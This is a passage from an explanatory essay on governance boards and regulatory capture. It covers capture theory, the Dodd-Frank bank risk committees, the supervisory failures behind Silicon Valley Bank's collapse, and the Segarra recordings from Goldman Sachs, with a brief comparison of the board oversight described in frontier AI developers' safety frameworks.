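# Governance Boards and the Safety of Powerful Technology: Evidence from Finance, Medicine, the Pandemic and AI

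## What governance boards do, and how capture is recognised

A governance board is a standing body with a formal duty to oversee an organisation's decisions or advise on them. Examples include company directors, the scientists who advise a drug regulator, the officials who examine a bank, and the outside trustees or auditors whom a company brings in. Companies and governments set up these bodies largely because the people who run an organisation can gain from risks that others bear. A bank's managers may earn bonuses on loans that go bad years later. A drug company profits from a medicine whose side effects fall on patients. A frontier AI developer (a company that trains the most capable general-purpose AI models) wins customers by releasing a model before its rivals do. The question is whether having a board changes what happens when a loan book, an approval or a release is worth billions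 of dollars.

A board may lack the legal power to stop anything. It may also have that power but not use it, because the people it oversees have come to steer its decisions. When the overseer is a public body, scholars call this regulatory capture, and they have argued for half a century about how to prove it.

### Four kinds of board and their powers

A company's board of directors has wide authority, but only over its own company. Directors can usually hire and dismiss the chief executive and reject management's plans. This is binding power, which means the authority to stop or change a decision without the consent of those who want it. The law generally expects directors to use it for the good of the company and its shareholders, so the safety of outsiders may come second unless the company's charter adds a public purpose. Large boards usually hand particular tasks, such as audit or risk,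 to a committee of a few directors, which has only the powers the full board delegates to it.

At the end of 2025, few AI developers had a board committee for risk. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) scored the safety frameworks of 12 developers and found board-level risk oversight at three. Under OpenAI's framework, a safety committee of the board can review decisions and demand reports, and the board "may reverse a decision". Naver, a South Korean internet company, leaves the final decision to its board or the board's risk committee. Anthropic's board approves the company's safety policy and receives reports under it, but has no designated risk committee. The other nine scored 10 percent or less, and at most of the 12 the chief executive kept substantial discretion over whether to go ahead. These scores measure formal powers, which a committee may hold for years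 without using.

The members of an expert advisory committee, often academics or clinicians with other jobs, read the evidence, discuss it and vote, but the official who asked for their advice can reject it. Their influence comes mostly from publicity, because an official who overrules a public vote will have to explain why.

A supervisor is a public agency, or an official of one, that continuously examines firms and can order them to change. In *I just cannot get you out of my head*, Veltrop and de Haan (2014), two researchers at the Dutch central bank, distinguish supervisors, who monitor whether firms follow the rules, from regulators, who set them. The law backs a supervisor's orders, and a firm that ignores them risks penalties. But much of the work is judging in private how hard to press a firm, so a supervisor can be lenient without outsiders seeing it.

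Outside trusts and auditors usually get their authority from documents the company has signed. A trust may have the right to appoint some directors, which lets it influence decisions without making them. An external auditor checks whether the company's controls work as the company says, and can report a failure or withhold approval, but normally cannot halt a product. How easily the company can change these documents matters as much as the powers they grant. Of the 12 developers in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, only Anthropic had a clear oversight body outside its board of directors.

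### Capture and what it takes to prove it

People suspected industries of steering their regulators before the practice was called "capture". In 1892 Richard Olney, a corporate lawyer who would soon become US attorney general, advised a railroad president not to seek repeal of the law that created the Interstate Commerce Commission, the new federal railroad regulator. Olney wrote that the commission satisfied the public's demand for supervision while supervising very little, and that as it aged it would become more inclined to take "the business and railroad view of things". In *Preventing Regulatory Capture*, Carpenter and Moss (2014) trace how often later writers quoted this letter as proof that the railroads had captured the commission.

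Economists took up the idea after 1971, when George Stigler's *The theory of economic regulation* argued that regulation is as a rule "acquired by the industry" and operates mainly for its benefit. The article has become the standard reference for "regulatory capture", although Carrigan and Coglianese note in *George J. Stigler, “The Theory of Economic Regulation”* that it does not contain the phrase. Stigler argued that industries seek to use the state's power to coerce, which no private firm has. An industry could use its political influence to get cash subsidies, but these attract newcomers who then share the money. It gains more from barriers to new rivals, curbs on substitute products and officially fixed prices. Stigler's example was the Civil Aeronautics Board, then the federal airline regulator, which had not admitted any new trunk airlines since its creation in 1938. Voters put up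 with such arrangements because each of them loses little and following the issue would take considerable effort. Producers organise more easily because they are few and have a great deal at stake. Stigler took this point from the economist Mancur Olson, according to ProMarket (2021).

Stigler tested the theory on state weight limits for trucks. By the early 1930s every American state limited the size and weight of trucks, which were taking short-haul freight from the railroads. Stigler reasoned that if economic interests shaped the limits, states would allow heavier trucks where farmers owned many trucks, where railroads carried freight over long distances and so faced less competition from trucks, and where the roads could bear the load. For four-wheeled trucks in 48 states, all three predictions held, and the three factors accounted for half of the variation in the limits. An extra 100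 miles of average rail haul was associated with a limit about 2,900 pounds higher. For six-wheeled trucks, the factors explained only a quarter of the variation, and the effect of road quality was estimated too imprecisely to distinguish it from zero.

The pattern fits Stigler's theory, but it would also fit a legislature that sensibly weighed farmers' needs and road damage, and the regression includes no data on what the railroads did. Texas and Louisiana provide more direct evidence. Both states allowed a payload of 14,000 pounds on trucks that served a single railroad station, but only 7,000 pounds on trucks that served two or more stations and so competed with the trains.

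The distance between a pattern and a cause is the main complaint of Carpenter and Moss. Every rule leaves somebody better off, so a search for winners will always find one. They define capture as regulation "consistently or repeatedly directed away from the public interest" and towards the regulated industry, by the industry's own intent and action. Anyone who alleges it should therefore show three things:

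1. what the public interest required, stated so that argument or evidence could prove the account wrong;
2. a shift in policy away from that and towards what the industry wanted;
3. deliberate action by the industry, effective enough to have plausibly caused an appreciable part of the shift.

People who allege capture very often skip the last of these. Olney's letter does not supply it, because it records what one interested lawyer expected of the commission, not what the commission did. Showing a motive is not enough either. The Federal Radio Commission declined to widen the broadcast band in 1927, and later scholars attributed the decision to quiet influence from stations that wanted no new competitors. Moss and Carpenter, in *A Focus on Evidence and Prevention*, report that a search of the historical record found essentially no evidence of such pressure, and that listeners and manufacturers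 had also supported the decision.

A standard this strict will miss some real cases, as its proponents accept. Doole, Stephens and Bertram (2024), writing about environmental regulation, define capture much more loosely, as the "quest by vested interests to exercise excessive influence", which would include failed attempts. *Regulatory capture's third face of power* (Li, 2023), a study of digital trade provisions in international agreements, raises a deeper difficulty. If an industry can shape what people take the public interest to be, then the benchmark used in the first step already reflects the industry's influence.

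Accusations of capture are easy to make without meeting that strict standard. *Regulatory Capture's Self‐Serving Application*, a study of rulemaking at the US Food and Drug Administration, found that interest groups tended to call a rulemaking captured when they had not got their way. The strict standard is better for judging accusations, including those against AI regulators, as long as nobody takes "not proven" to mean "did not happen".

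Capture also comes in degrees, which Moss and Carpenter define with a simple inequality. Let *B* be the benefits of a regulation, *K* its costs, *C* the loss that capture causes, and η the least net benefit that would justify having the regulation at all. Without capture, the regulation is worth keeping if *B* − *K* ≥ η. Capture is strong if it pushes the net benefit below that threshold, so that *B* − *K* − *C* < η, and weak if it doesn't. With benefits of 10, costs of 4 and a threshold of zero, capture is strong only if it causes a loss of more than 6. Weak capture is a reason to repair the regulation, and strong capture is a reason to abolish it or start again. Moss and Carpenter suspect that strong capture is quite rare, though they base this mostly on American agencies.

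They also think industries now press for weaker rules and enforcement more often than for barriers against rivals, and they call the result corrosive capture. This kind of capture matters most for safety. Abolishing the overseer is a poor remedy for it, because the industry wanted weak oversight to begin with.

Political interference, a separate fault, is pressure from elected officials or their appointees on a decision that law or practice assigns to experts. It can occur without any company's involvement, but outsiders can easily confuse it with capture. The Minerals Management Service, which regulated offshore drilling in the United States, became a standard example of capture after the Deepwater Horizon oil spill of 2010. Christopher Carrigan's research, which Moss and Carpenter summarise, found that voters and legislators had also pushed the agency towards the industry by giving it conflicting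 aims. Legislators are entitled to set an agency's aims, so that alone was not interference. It would have been interference if they had pressed the agency over a particular decision that the law left to its staff.

Many countries made their bank supervisors independent because ministers had pressed them to be lenient with weak banks. Veltrop and de Haan warn that supervisors free of political control run a greater risk of capture by the industry. Industry pressure can also come through politicians, since firms that fund a politician's campaign can ask the politician to press the supervisor for them.

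### Cultural capture

An official may favour an industry without being bribed, threatened or promised a job. *Cultural capture among regulators* (2025), a systematic review of 39 studies, defines cultural capture as social and psychological processes that align regulators' beliefs and behaviour with those of the firms they oversee and marginalise other viewpoints. The review groups ten mechanisms under five concepts: closeness, homogeneity, avoidance, identities and networks. As a rough illustration, a bank examiner might work in the bank's offices (closeness), have gone to the same kind of university as the bankers (homogeneity), prefer not to quarrel with people they see every morning (avoidance), identify more as a finance professional than as a civil servant (identities), and have friends across the industry (networks).

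In *Cultural Capture and the Financial Crisis* (2014), the legal scholar James Kwak used a similar idea to explain why American agencies so often sided with banks before the 2008 crisis. Kwak argues that regulators more readily accept a position from people they see as part of their own group, people of higher status, and people in their social circle. In one experiment he cites, players whom researchers had labelled "stars" after a trivia quiz received better offers of money, although the label was effectively random. In an anecdote from 2010, staff preparing a new consumer protection agency visited a large financial institution. An executive there introduced himself to an employee of the bank's regulator, whom he mistook for one of the visitors, and the employee replied, "No, I'm one of you."

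Experimental games played for small sums show that status and group loyalty can sway a judgement. They do not show how much either matters in a dispute over bank capital, where officials also have arguments, careers and superiors to consider. Kwak admits that in most cases nobody will be able to prove that cultural capture decided the outcome, and concedes in *Cultural Capture in Black and White* (2016) that regulatory decisions are "always overdetermined".

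Veltrop and de Haan tried to measure cultural capture directly by surveying staff at the two Dutch financial supervisors. They asked, among other things, whether criticism of the financial sector felt like a personal insult. Supervisors who had spent longer in the industry identified with it more, and those who identified with it more reported doing their jobs less well. Both links were modest, with coefficients of about 0.18. The link between identifying with the industry and poorer work disappeared among supervisors with a strong sense of belonging to their own profession, which suggests that strengthening this sense could be a remedy. But the survey measured performance by asking supervisors how their boss would rate them on matters such as completing assigned duties. It did not record whether they had treated banks leniently, so it is better evidence for the psychology of cultural capture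 than for its effect on decisions.

Carpenter and Moss apply the same three-part test to cultural capture as to any other kind: the intellectual climate must have changed, firms must have deliberately worked to change it, and the public must have lost by it. *Cultural capture among regulators* uses a definition that does not require intent, and much of what it covers would fail the stricter test. The distinction matters less for a board than for assigning blame, because a board that hears only one side may go wrong whether or not anyone planned it. A reply to Stigler, published in ProMarket's series on the fiftieth anniversary of his article, argues that regulators' beliefs about consequences nearly always matter greatly, and that scholars should look harder at what information regulators receive and find credible.

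### How to tell whether a board mattered

A board mattered if the decision would probably have been different without it. This test does not measure capture, since a completely honest board may change nothing because management can ignore it, while a captured board may change a great deal by making a bad decision look respectable, which is roughly what Olney expected the railroad commission to do. The test also does not depend on outcomes. A bank can fail even with careful directors, and luck can keep a reckless bank going for years. Kwak notes that bad outcomes do not prove bad policy, because policies work by changing the odds.

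Nobody can rerun a decision without the board to see what difference it made, and the surviving record overrepresents failures. Scandals produce hearings, lawsuits and leaked emails, but there is usually no announcement when directors talk a chief executive out of a plan, or when the chief executive drops it expecting a refusal. Carpenter and Moss make the same point about public agencies, whose defences against capture work "almost invisibly". Famous cases will therefore understate how often boards succeed. But a useless board has no prevented plans to announce, so a lack of announcements is not evidence that a board works.

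The strongest evidence that a board influences management is a case in which management had settled on a course, the board objected, and the course changed while the money at stake stayed the same. A comparison of two similar organisations that faced the same choice, only one of which had a board, would be nearly as strong. A board's approval of something management already wanted is almost no evidence for or against its influence.

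Six questions help to judge what a board could have done in a given case.

- Who appoints the members, and who can remove them? A member whom the chief executive or a minister can dismiss at will has a standing reason to keep quiet.
- What do the members learn, and from whom? Nolan McCarty's work on complex industries, which Moss and Carpenter discuss, shows that regulators who depend on firms for technical information may reach decisions that suit those firms even while they pursue the public interest.
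- What can the board bind? The power to delay a product differs from the power to dismiss the person who wants to sell it, and both differ from a right to be consulted.
- Who pays the members and their staff, and could the payer stop?
- What expertise do the members have, and how much time? Expertise often comes through the revolving door, the movement of staff between a regulator and the firms it regulates. About half of Dutch financial supervisors came from the industry, according to Veltrop and de Haan, who add that agencies need such people to understand new financial products.
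- What does the board publish? Votes, minutes and dissents make a board harder to ignore, and without them outsiders can seldom work out afterwards whether it changed anything.

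## Risk committees on bank boards after 2008, and the failure of Silicon Valley Bank

Researchers can seldom compare similar organisations with and without a board, but a 2010 American law came close to allowing this for banks. The Dodd-Frank Act, Congress's main response to the 2007–2008 financial crisis, required every publicly traded bank with at least $10 billion in assets to have a board risk committee that oversees how the bank measures and limits its risks. Banks with at least $50 billion also had to appoint a chief risk officer to run that work day to day. The deadline was January 2015 for appointing the officer and July 2015 for setting up the committee. In 2018 Congress raised the committee threshold to $50 billion.

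Lawmakers seem to have reasoned that boards had let managers take excessive risks, and that a few directors with the time and the duty to study risk would restrain them. In 2011, the commission that Congress set up to investigate the crisis similarly blamed "dramatic failures of corporate governance and risk management" at many large institutions. The act gives the committee an oversight role, which includes reviewing the bank's risk policies and checking that the risk staff are independent and that pay takes account of risk. Stulz, Tompkins and colleagues (2026) write in *Why Do Bank Boards Have Risk Committees?* that they know of no evidence or theory from that time showing that a compulsory committee would make banks safer or more valuable. In 2006, 24 of the 61 banks in their sample with more than $10 billion in assets had already chosen to have a risk committee, and from 2014 the share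 was above 90 percent.

### What the mandate changed

In 2024 Lakshmi Balasubramanyan, Naveen Daniel, Joseph Haubrich and Lalitha Naveen published a study of the mandate's effect on risk, which they summarise in *What Dodd-Frank Tells Us About the Impact of Risk Oversight Functions*, on the CLS Blue Sky Blog. They used data on bank and financial holding companies from 2005 to 2018 and two methods of separating the mandate's effect from other influences on banks in those years.

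One method, difference-in-differences, compares changes over time in two groups. The law covered both groups of banks, but the control banks already complied when it passed and the treated banks did not. Suppose, with invented figures, that the typical daily swing in share price fell from 3 percent to 2 percent at the treated banks and from 3 percent to 2.2 percent at the control banks. The fall of 0.8 percentage points at the control banks is an estimate of what would have happened anyway, which leaves 0.2 points as the estimated effect of the committee. Dodd-Frank's many other rules applied to both groups, so their effects should largely cancel out, provided that the two groups would otherwise have moved in parallel. The economists also left out the years between the law's passage and each bank's compliance. For a bank that set up its committee in 2012, they counted 2010 and earlier as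 "before" and 2013 onwards as "after".

The other method, regression discontinuity, uses the asset threshold. A bank with $11 billion in assets probably resembles one with $9 billion, but only the larger bank had to have a committee. Using data from 2011 onwards, the economists compared banks above the threshold that the law had forced to set up a committee with banks below it that had none. To get enough banks, they had to include those with assets from $3 billion to $17 billion, a range wide enough that banks at either end could differ in other ways. They could not use this method for chief risk officers because too few banks had assets near $50 billion.

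The main measure of risk was the standard deviation of a bank's daily share returns. Other measures were tail risk (losses on the worst days), the expected frequency of default, the use of derivatives, and bad loans. Varying the method, the risk measure and other details gave 120 versions of the statistical test. Risk was significantly lower in 3 percent of them, significantly higher in 14 percent, and not significantly different in 83 percent.

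A few significant results would appear by chance even if the committees had no effect, so the 3 percent does not support the mandate. The 14 percent also does not show that committees made banks riskier, because the 120 tests reuse the same banks and are far from independent. Balasubramanyan and colleagues conclude that the mandate had no significant causal effect on risk, but this applies only to banks that had not wanted a committee. Banks that had already chosen one served as the comparison group, so this test could not show whether they benefited.

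### Voluntary committees and independent risk staff

Stulz and colleagues found that, during the financial crisis, large banks that had a risk committee in 2006 did no better than those without one on share-price volatility, tail risk, loan losses or stock returns, and had a lower return on assets. That test used only 77 observations, so it could easily have missed a modest benefit. The researchers then followed large banks from 2003 to 2018, treating committees set up before 2010 as voluntary and later ones as forced by the law.

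Banks that set up a risk committee in or after 2010 showed no reduction in risk on any measure. Banks that had voluntarily set one up earlier had lower tail risk afterwards, but also higher day-to-day volatility, lower returns on equity and lower stock returns.

The members' expertise made a clearer difference. The study counted members as risk experts if they had served on another organisation's risk committee, had been a finance chief or treasurer elsewhere, or held an MBA or a master's degree in finance. At banks with voluntary committees, going from no experts to half the committee was associated with a fall in bad loans of 0.25 percent of assets, which is large compared with the 2006 average of 0.5 percent for banks with committees. More expertise at these banks also went with a higher Sharpe ratio, the return above the risk-free rate divided by the volatility of returns. On compulsory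 committees, however, more expertise went with higher loan losses. Expertise was apparently not enough when the bank did not want the committee, although banks with growing loan losses may also have recruited experts because of them.

One of the researchers interviewed 19 committee chairs in 2017, 14 of them at banks, about what their committees did. The chairs said they spoke directly with the chief risk officer, often by telephone between meetings, without going through the chief executive. None of the chairs whose firms had formed a committee because of the law wanted to return its work to the audit committee. They estimated that regulatory matters took up about 54 percent of meeting time on average, much of it spent preparing for inspections or dealing with the results. The researchers had two AI language models classify the bank transcripts. Among the chairs who addressed whether committees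 had enough time for new or developing issues, 38 percent thought so according to one model and 75 percent according to the other.

The interviews are evidence that these committees do more than sign what management gives them, but they are weaker evidence that the committees change decisions. Chairs who agree to a long interview may be unusually engaged, and all of them were describing their own work. On a scale from 1 (never) to 5, they rated how often they disagreed with management on risk policy at an average of 1.7. This low average might mean that chairs and risk officers settle differences early, but it might also mean that chairs defer to management.

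Other research looks at the staff who supply a committee with information. For a 2010 version of their study, Andrew Ellul and Vijay Yerramilli collected data by hand on how the 74 largest listed American bank holding companies organised their risk staff, and combined the data into an index of the risk function's strength and independence. The later version, *Stronger Risk Controls, Lower Risk* (Ellul and Yerramilli, 2012), reports that banks with a high index before the crisis had lower tail risk, fewer bad loans and better returns during it. Over 1995 to 2010, a higher index in one year was also associated with lower tail risk later.

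The three studies are consistent with one another if a risk committee depends on staff who can find bad news and are free to report it. Dodd-Frank could require banks to have a committee and a chief risk officer, but it could not as easily give that officer standing with the people who make the loans. A less encouraging explanation is that cautious banks may choose strong risk staff and expert committees because they are cautious, in which case neither the staff nor the committee causes much of the difference. The mandate, the closest thing here to an experiment, produced no measurable effect. Both explanations predict that result, and both imply that legislators should expect little from the committee alone.

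### Why a good committee might not lower risk

Stulz and colleagues argue that a risk committee should be expected to prevent excessive risk, meaning risk for which the bank is not adequately paid, rather than to lower risk overall. Banks make money by taking risks, and directors who trust their bank's measurements may reasonably let it take more of them. Stulz and colleagues test for excessive risk with the Sharpe ratio because it can improve even as volatility rises. Balasubramanyan and colleagues similarly note that some banks may have discovered they were taking too few risks.

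This is a fair objection to judging committees by volatility, but it does not show that the mandate worked, since banks that set up committees under the law had no better risk-adjusted returns either. The objection also rests on shareholders' returns. A gamble can pay shareholders well while leaving depositors, other banks or the government to bear the worst losses, and Congress passed the act largely because of those losses. Studies of share prices in the mostly calm years after 2010 could also miss almost all of a good committee's value if that value lies mainly in preventing a collapse that might happen once in thirty years.

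### What Silicon Valley Bank's directors knew

Silicon Valley Bank, which lent to and took deposits from technology and life-science companies, had a risk committee when it failed on 10 March 2023. *Is Deference to Risk Committees Hazardous?* (2023), a summary in Today's General Counsel, pointed out that Signature Bank and First Republic Bank, two other American banks that collapsed that spring, had them too. Seven weeks after Silicon Valley Bank failed, the Federal Reserve (2023), the US central bank and Silicon Valley Bank's main federal supervisor, published a review of the failure and of its own part in it. The Fed had an interest in blaming the bank, but it released confidential records and criticised its own staff at length.

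Silicon Valley Bank tripled in size between 2019 and 2021 as technology companies deposited the money they had raised from investors. Most deposits were too large for government insurance to cover in full, so depositors had reason to leave at the first sign of trouble. The bank put much of the money into long-term securities. When interest rates rose in 2022, those securities lost value and customers began to withdraw cash. On 8 March 2023 the bank announced that it had lost $1.8 billion selling securities and planned to raise new capital. Customers withdrew more than $40 billion the next day, and managers expected them to withdraw over $100 billion more the day after. Together these withdrawals would have come to about 85 percent of the bank's deposits.

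According to the Federal Reserve, management did not give the full board adequate information. Although conditions had been getting worse, updates to directors did not properly highlight the shortage of ready cash until November 2022, four months before the failure. But directors had other warnings, since the bank had exceeded its own limits on long-term interest-rate risk on and off since 2017, and supervisors had repeatedly reported weaknesses. The Fed found that the board put short-run profit ahead of risk management and often treated supervisors' criticisms as a compliance exercise. One director told supervisors in 2022 that controls always lag growth. Through that year, senior managers' pay depended on short-term earnings and the return on equity, with no measure of risk, even though the Dodd-Frank committee was meant to oversee, among other things, the link between pay and risk.

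In April 2022 the bank dealt with a breach of its interest-rate limit by changing an assumption in its model, and left the underlying risk in place. The assumption concerned how long depositors would keep their money at the bank. A simplified formula shows why this matters. If interest rates rise by Δ*r*, the loss in a bank's value is roughly

(*A* × *a* − *L* × *l*) × Δ*r*

where *A* is its assets, *L* its deposits, and *a* and *l* are their durations, which measure in years how sensitive each is to interest rates. Take a bank with assets of 100, deposits of 90 and capital of 10, and let the assets have a duration of five years. If deposits have a duration of one year, a rise of two percentage points costs the bank (500 − 90) × 0.02 = 8.2, most of its capital. If the bank assumes four years instead, because it expects depositors to stay and accept low interest, the estimated loss is (500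 − 360) × 0.02 = 2.8. The securities are the same in both cases, but a breach of the limit can vanish from the report.

The bank also removed hedges, contracts that would have protected it against rising rates. From July 2022 it repeatedly failed its own tests of whether it could meet withdrawals under stress. Management arranged more borrowing capacity, though too slowly, and switched to less conservative assumptions in the tests. In 2022 the bank did not test its ability to borrow from the discount window, the Fed's emergency lending facility. The Fed thinks better preparation would probably not have saved the bank but could have made the failure more orderly.

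Stulz and colleagues regard checking risk measurements as the main reason for having a risk committee, because directors who cannot trust the figures cannot tell how much risk managers are taking. At Silicon Valley Bank, managers were able to change how the bank measured its compliance with the limits meant to restrain them. The directors had binding power and could have refused the new assumptions, kept the hedges or replaced the chief executive, but the Fed's account does not show them changing any course that management wanted.

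### Why examiners waited

Silicon Valley Bank had 31 open supervisory findings when it failed, about three times as many as similar banks. These were formal demands to fix a problem, and supervisors had marked 12 for immediate attention. Three of those 12, all dated 31 May 2022, concerned the effectiveness of the board, the internal auditors and the risk-management programme. But only one finding in the Federal Reserve's published list, from November 2022, dealt with the modelling of interest-rate risk, while more than a dozen dealt with computer systems and data and six with access to cash. Examiners had noticed interest-rate problems in 2020, 2021 and 2022 but had raised them only as advice or spoken remarks.

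Supervisors were even slower to change the bank's ratings. They rated its management satisfactory every year from 2017 to 2021, and its liquidity, or access to cash, strong as late as May 2021. They first lowered a rating in August 2022, then spent more than seven months preparing an agreement that would have required the bank to correct its weaknesses. The bank failed before they delivered it.

Part of the delay came from how the Fed sorted banks by size. In February 2021 Silicon Valley Bank moved into the group for banks with more than $100 billion in assets, which faces stricter standards. The Fed had raised that threshold from $50 billion in 2018, which by its own estimate delayed closer supervision of the bank by at least three years. The San Francisco Fed, which supervised the bank, had about 8 people on it before the move and built a new team of 20 afterward. In November 2021 the new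 team found fundamental weaknesses in how the bank managed its cash. But colleagues had rated the bank satisfactory that July, and staff questioned whether they could reasonably change the rating so soon.

In interviews for the review, supervisory staff also repeatedly described pressure to reduce the burden on banks and to meet a higher standard of evidence before acting. No formal policy required this, but staff inferred it from internal discussions and from the actions of senior officials. In 2021 examiners told the bank to expect an enforcement agreement on its information technology, then dropped the matter because they thought policymakers would not pursue it. The regional branch had the legal authority to lower ratings itself, but in practice it sought agreement from staff at the Board of Governors in Washington. The Fed's supervisory staff also shrank by 3 percent between 2016 and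 2022, while the banking industry's assets grew by 37 percent.

The Fed's checks on its own supervisors did not catch the problem. Every year from 2019 to 2022, staff in Washington rated the San Francisco Fed's supervision of both groups of banks as "Strong" or "Effective". In 2022 they wrote that the team supervising Silicon Valley Bank had shown superior ability.

This record is weak evidence of capture in Carpenter and Moss's strict sense, because it contains no evidence of deliberate action by the bank or the industry that held the examiners back. The pressure staff described came from the Fed's own leadership and concerned banks in general, so it is not evidence of political interference in this bank's supervision either. The supervisors had the facts and much of the authority they needed, but came to believe acting too early was riskier for them than acting too late.

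### The 2026 reassessment

Michelle Bowman, a Fed governor who later became vice chair for supervision, objected to the 2023 review from the start. Central Banking's *Fed's Bowman questions Barr's bank failures report* quotes her complaint that it was "the product of one board member", Michael Barr, who then held the post. The Fed later commissioned a new review from Starling, a consulting firm. The Fed's page *Independent Review of the 2023 U.S. Bank Failures* describes the earlier review as quick, limited in scope and done by internal staff.

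Bowman announced Starling's initial findings on 18 September 2026. As NBC Palm Springs reported in *Federal Reserve Review Finds Supervisors Missed Warning Signs Before SVB Collapse* (2026), Starling found that supervisors knew, or should have known, of the bank's main weaknesses by March 2022 and did not act decisively. It blamed confusion over who could decide and a longstanding "culture of risk aversion", in which some staff thought it safer to do nothing unless they were certain they were right. Much of this matches the 2023 review.

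The two reviews disagree about where the caution came from. The Fed concluded in 2023 that looser rules after 2018, and a less assertive approach under Randal Quarles, Barr's predecessor, had impeded supervision. Starling found that neither the 2018 changes nor any directive from Quarles had caused the delays, and Bowman notes that Quarles had left the post in October 2021, before the weaknesses became most apparent. Quarles may still have influenced supervisors without a directive, because staff interviewed in 2023 described a change in expectations without a formal order, and the habits he encouraged could have persisted after he left. The reviews also differ on whether social media fuelled the bank run. The Fed said in 2023 that it had, but according to The Tribune's *Fed review finds supervisory delays contributed to Silicon Valley Bank failure*, 96 percent of the online discussion of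 the run came after the failure was inevitable.

The sponsors of both reviews had something at stake. Barr was examining an institution he helped to lead, though most of the events happened before he became vice chair. Bowman had voted for the looser rules that the new review cleared of blame. In a June 2026 letter published by the Senate Banking Committee (2026), senators wrote that Starling appeared to be "deeply connected" to Quarles. Elizabeth Warren, the committee's senior Democrat, said the findings seemed to "rewrite history".

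The day after Bowman's speech, the Fed had still not released the full report. The preliminary version mainly assesses the conclusions of three earlier government reviews, as Campbell (2026) explains in *SVB report explores existing record, leaves new insights for later*. Several of the bank's independent directors have spoken to Starling's founder, but several former Fed employees have refused, according to American Banker's *Fed SVB probe pledges to be apolitical. Observers aren't so sure*. Starling may therefore learn more about what happened in the boardroom than about why the examiners waited.

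## Bank supervisors since 2008: Goldman Sachs, Wells Fargo and the dispute over capital rules

The caution that reviewers found among Silicon Valley Bank's examiners had a precedent at the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, the regional branch of the Fed that supervises several of the largest American banks. In 2009 its president, William Dudley, asked David Beim, a finance professor at Columbia University and former banker, to find out why its supervisors had not seen the financial crisis coming. ProPublica, an investigative news organisation, reports that Beim could ask any employee anything, on the understanding that the results would stay secret.

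Beim's 27-page report blamed the New York Fed's culture. It said examiners were afraid to contradict their superiors, and layers of managers seeking consensus weakened their findings. Several staff thought supervisors had deferred too much to the banks. One supervisor told Beim, "Within three weeks on the job, I saw the capture set in." Senior officials asked Beim to remove the remark, but he refused. He recommended hiring experts who would challenge the prevailing view, even if some of them proved disruptive. Hardly anyone noticed the report when the commission investigating the crisis published it in 2011, among hundreds of other documents.

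### Carmen Segarra at Goldman Sachs

One of the experts the New York Fed hired was Carmen Segarra, a lawyer who had spent more than 13 years helping banks comply with rules. She joined its team inside Goldman Sachs in October 2011. Worried by what she saw, she secretly recorded about 46 hours of meetings. ProPublica and the radio programme This American Life published excerpts in September 2014. Supervisors' discussions are confidential, so the recordings are rare direct evidence of how examiners talk about a bank among themselves.

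One dispute concerned a January 2012 deal in which Banco Santander, a Spanish bank that needed to show it had enough capital, transferred shares in its Brazilian subsidiary to Goldman. Goldman would hold the shares for a few years and then return them, for a fee of about $40 million. Michael Silva, who led the New York Fed's team at Goldman, thought the deal "legal but shady" because it made Santander look healthier than it was. He especially wanted to ask about a clause that seemed to require the Fed's consent. When a Goldman executive replied that the clause was only for the firm's own benefit, the examiners moved on. Afterwards one of them worried that hard questions might discourage Goldman from volunteering information, although the law already requires banks to give the New York Fed whatever it asks for.

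Deference does not explain all of this, because the New York Fed's general counsel had also warned Silva against claiming powers the New York Fed did not have. It is also far from obvious that a supervisor should block a lawful deal that both banks had agreed to. Dudley defended the decision at a November 2014 hearing, recorded in the Senate Banking Committee's *Regulatory Capture* (2015). He said that staff had checked with the Bank of Spain, which did not object, and had made Goldman tell Santander that the Fed had not approved the deal.

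The New York Fed's authority was less in doubt in Segarra's main assignment, to establish whether Goldman had a firm-wide policy on conflicts of interest on 1 November 2011, as Fed guidance called for. Goldman executives told her that they had no single policy, and two of the firm's six divisions had policies dating only from December 2011. ProPublica's *High-Level Fed Committee Overruled Carmen Segarra’s Finding on Goldman* recounts that she compared Goldman with Morgan Stanley, whose policy covered every employee and gave 20 examples of conflicts. According to Segarra and another examiner who was present, specialists stationed at other large banks agreed that Goldman fell short.

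In May 2012 a colleague pointed out to Silva that Goldman's website had a code of conduct with a section on conflicts of interest. Silva then spent 40 minutes pressing Segarra to say that Goldman had the basic pieces of a policy but needed to improve it dramatically. Segarra refused, but offered to let her superiors overrule her once she had submitted her conclusion. A week later Silva fired her. A committee of senior officials from across the Federal Reserve System also rejected her finding. She never appeared before the committee, and the Fed would not disclose the date of its decision.

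The New York Fed (2014) "categorically rejects" the allegations about its supervision. It says it dismissed Segarra purely for her performance, and notes that she had never worked as an examiner and had asked for $7 million to settle her complaint. Goldman said she was wrong about its policy. A judge dismissed her lawsuit without ruling on whether her account was true. Some colleagues found her abrasive, and the recordings partly support this, since she sometimes interrupted people and could be blunt.

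Segarra's manner is unlikely to be the whole explanation. Beim had described the same habits two years before she arrived, and specialists at other banks had similar complaints. In recordings that ProPublica published, her manager says that the senior Fed official at JPMorgan had left the specialists there without access to anything. The manager also tells Segarra to use the word "definitely" only when her colleagues agree.

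This looks like cultural capture in the looser sense. Examiners who worked in Goldman's offices wanted good relations with the people they saw every day, and their own managers rewarded agreement. But no recording published so far includes Goldman asking the Fed to soften the finding, so the case lacks the deliberate industry action that Carpenter and Moss require. The harm is also uncertain, because under Silva's wording the Fed would still have told Goldman to improve its policy, and the difference from Segarra's version may have mattered more to the examiners than to the bank.

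Senators at the 2014 hearing saw a more obvious problem in who appoints the New York Fed's president. Banks elect six of the nine directors on its board. Three of the six come from the banks themselves and have no say in choosing the president, but the other three do. Jack Reed, a Democratic senator, argued that this let the industry help choose its own supervisor. Dudley, who had worked at Goldman for 21 years, replied that the Fed's Board of Governors in Washington must approve the choice. He also said he had carried out most of Beim's recommendations. Examiners moved to another bank every three to five years, and their annual reviews took into account their willingness to speak up. Beim told the senators that less had changed than he had hoped.

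### Ratings, careers and lobbying

Recordings from one team cannot show how common leniency is. Better evidence comes from about 5,000 state-chartered banks, most of them small. State and federal examiners take turns inspecting many of these banks on a fixed schedule, using the same rating scale from 1 (sound) to 5 (close to failure). *Inconsistent Regulators* (Agarwal, Lucca and colleagues, 2012) compares the ratings that state and federal examiners gave the same bank. Because the schedule is fixed, a weak bank cannot choose the gentler examiner for its next inspection, so differences between banks should not distort the comparison.

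Federal examiners lowered ratings about twice as often as state examiners. Banks also reported more bad loans and lower profits when federal examiners were in charge, which suggests they acknowledged losses sooner than they otherwise would have. States with more lenient examiners had more bank failures. The study covered banks with less than $10 billion in assets from 1996 to 2010, according to American Banker's *Are State Regulators Too Lax?*, so it does not show how examiners treat a bank the size of Goldman.

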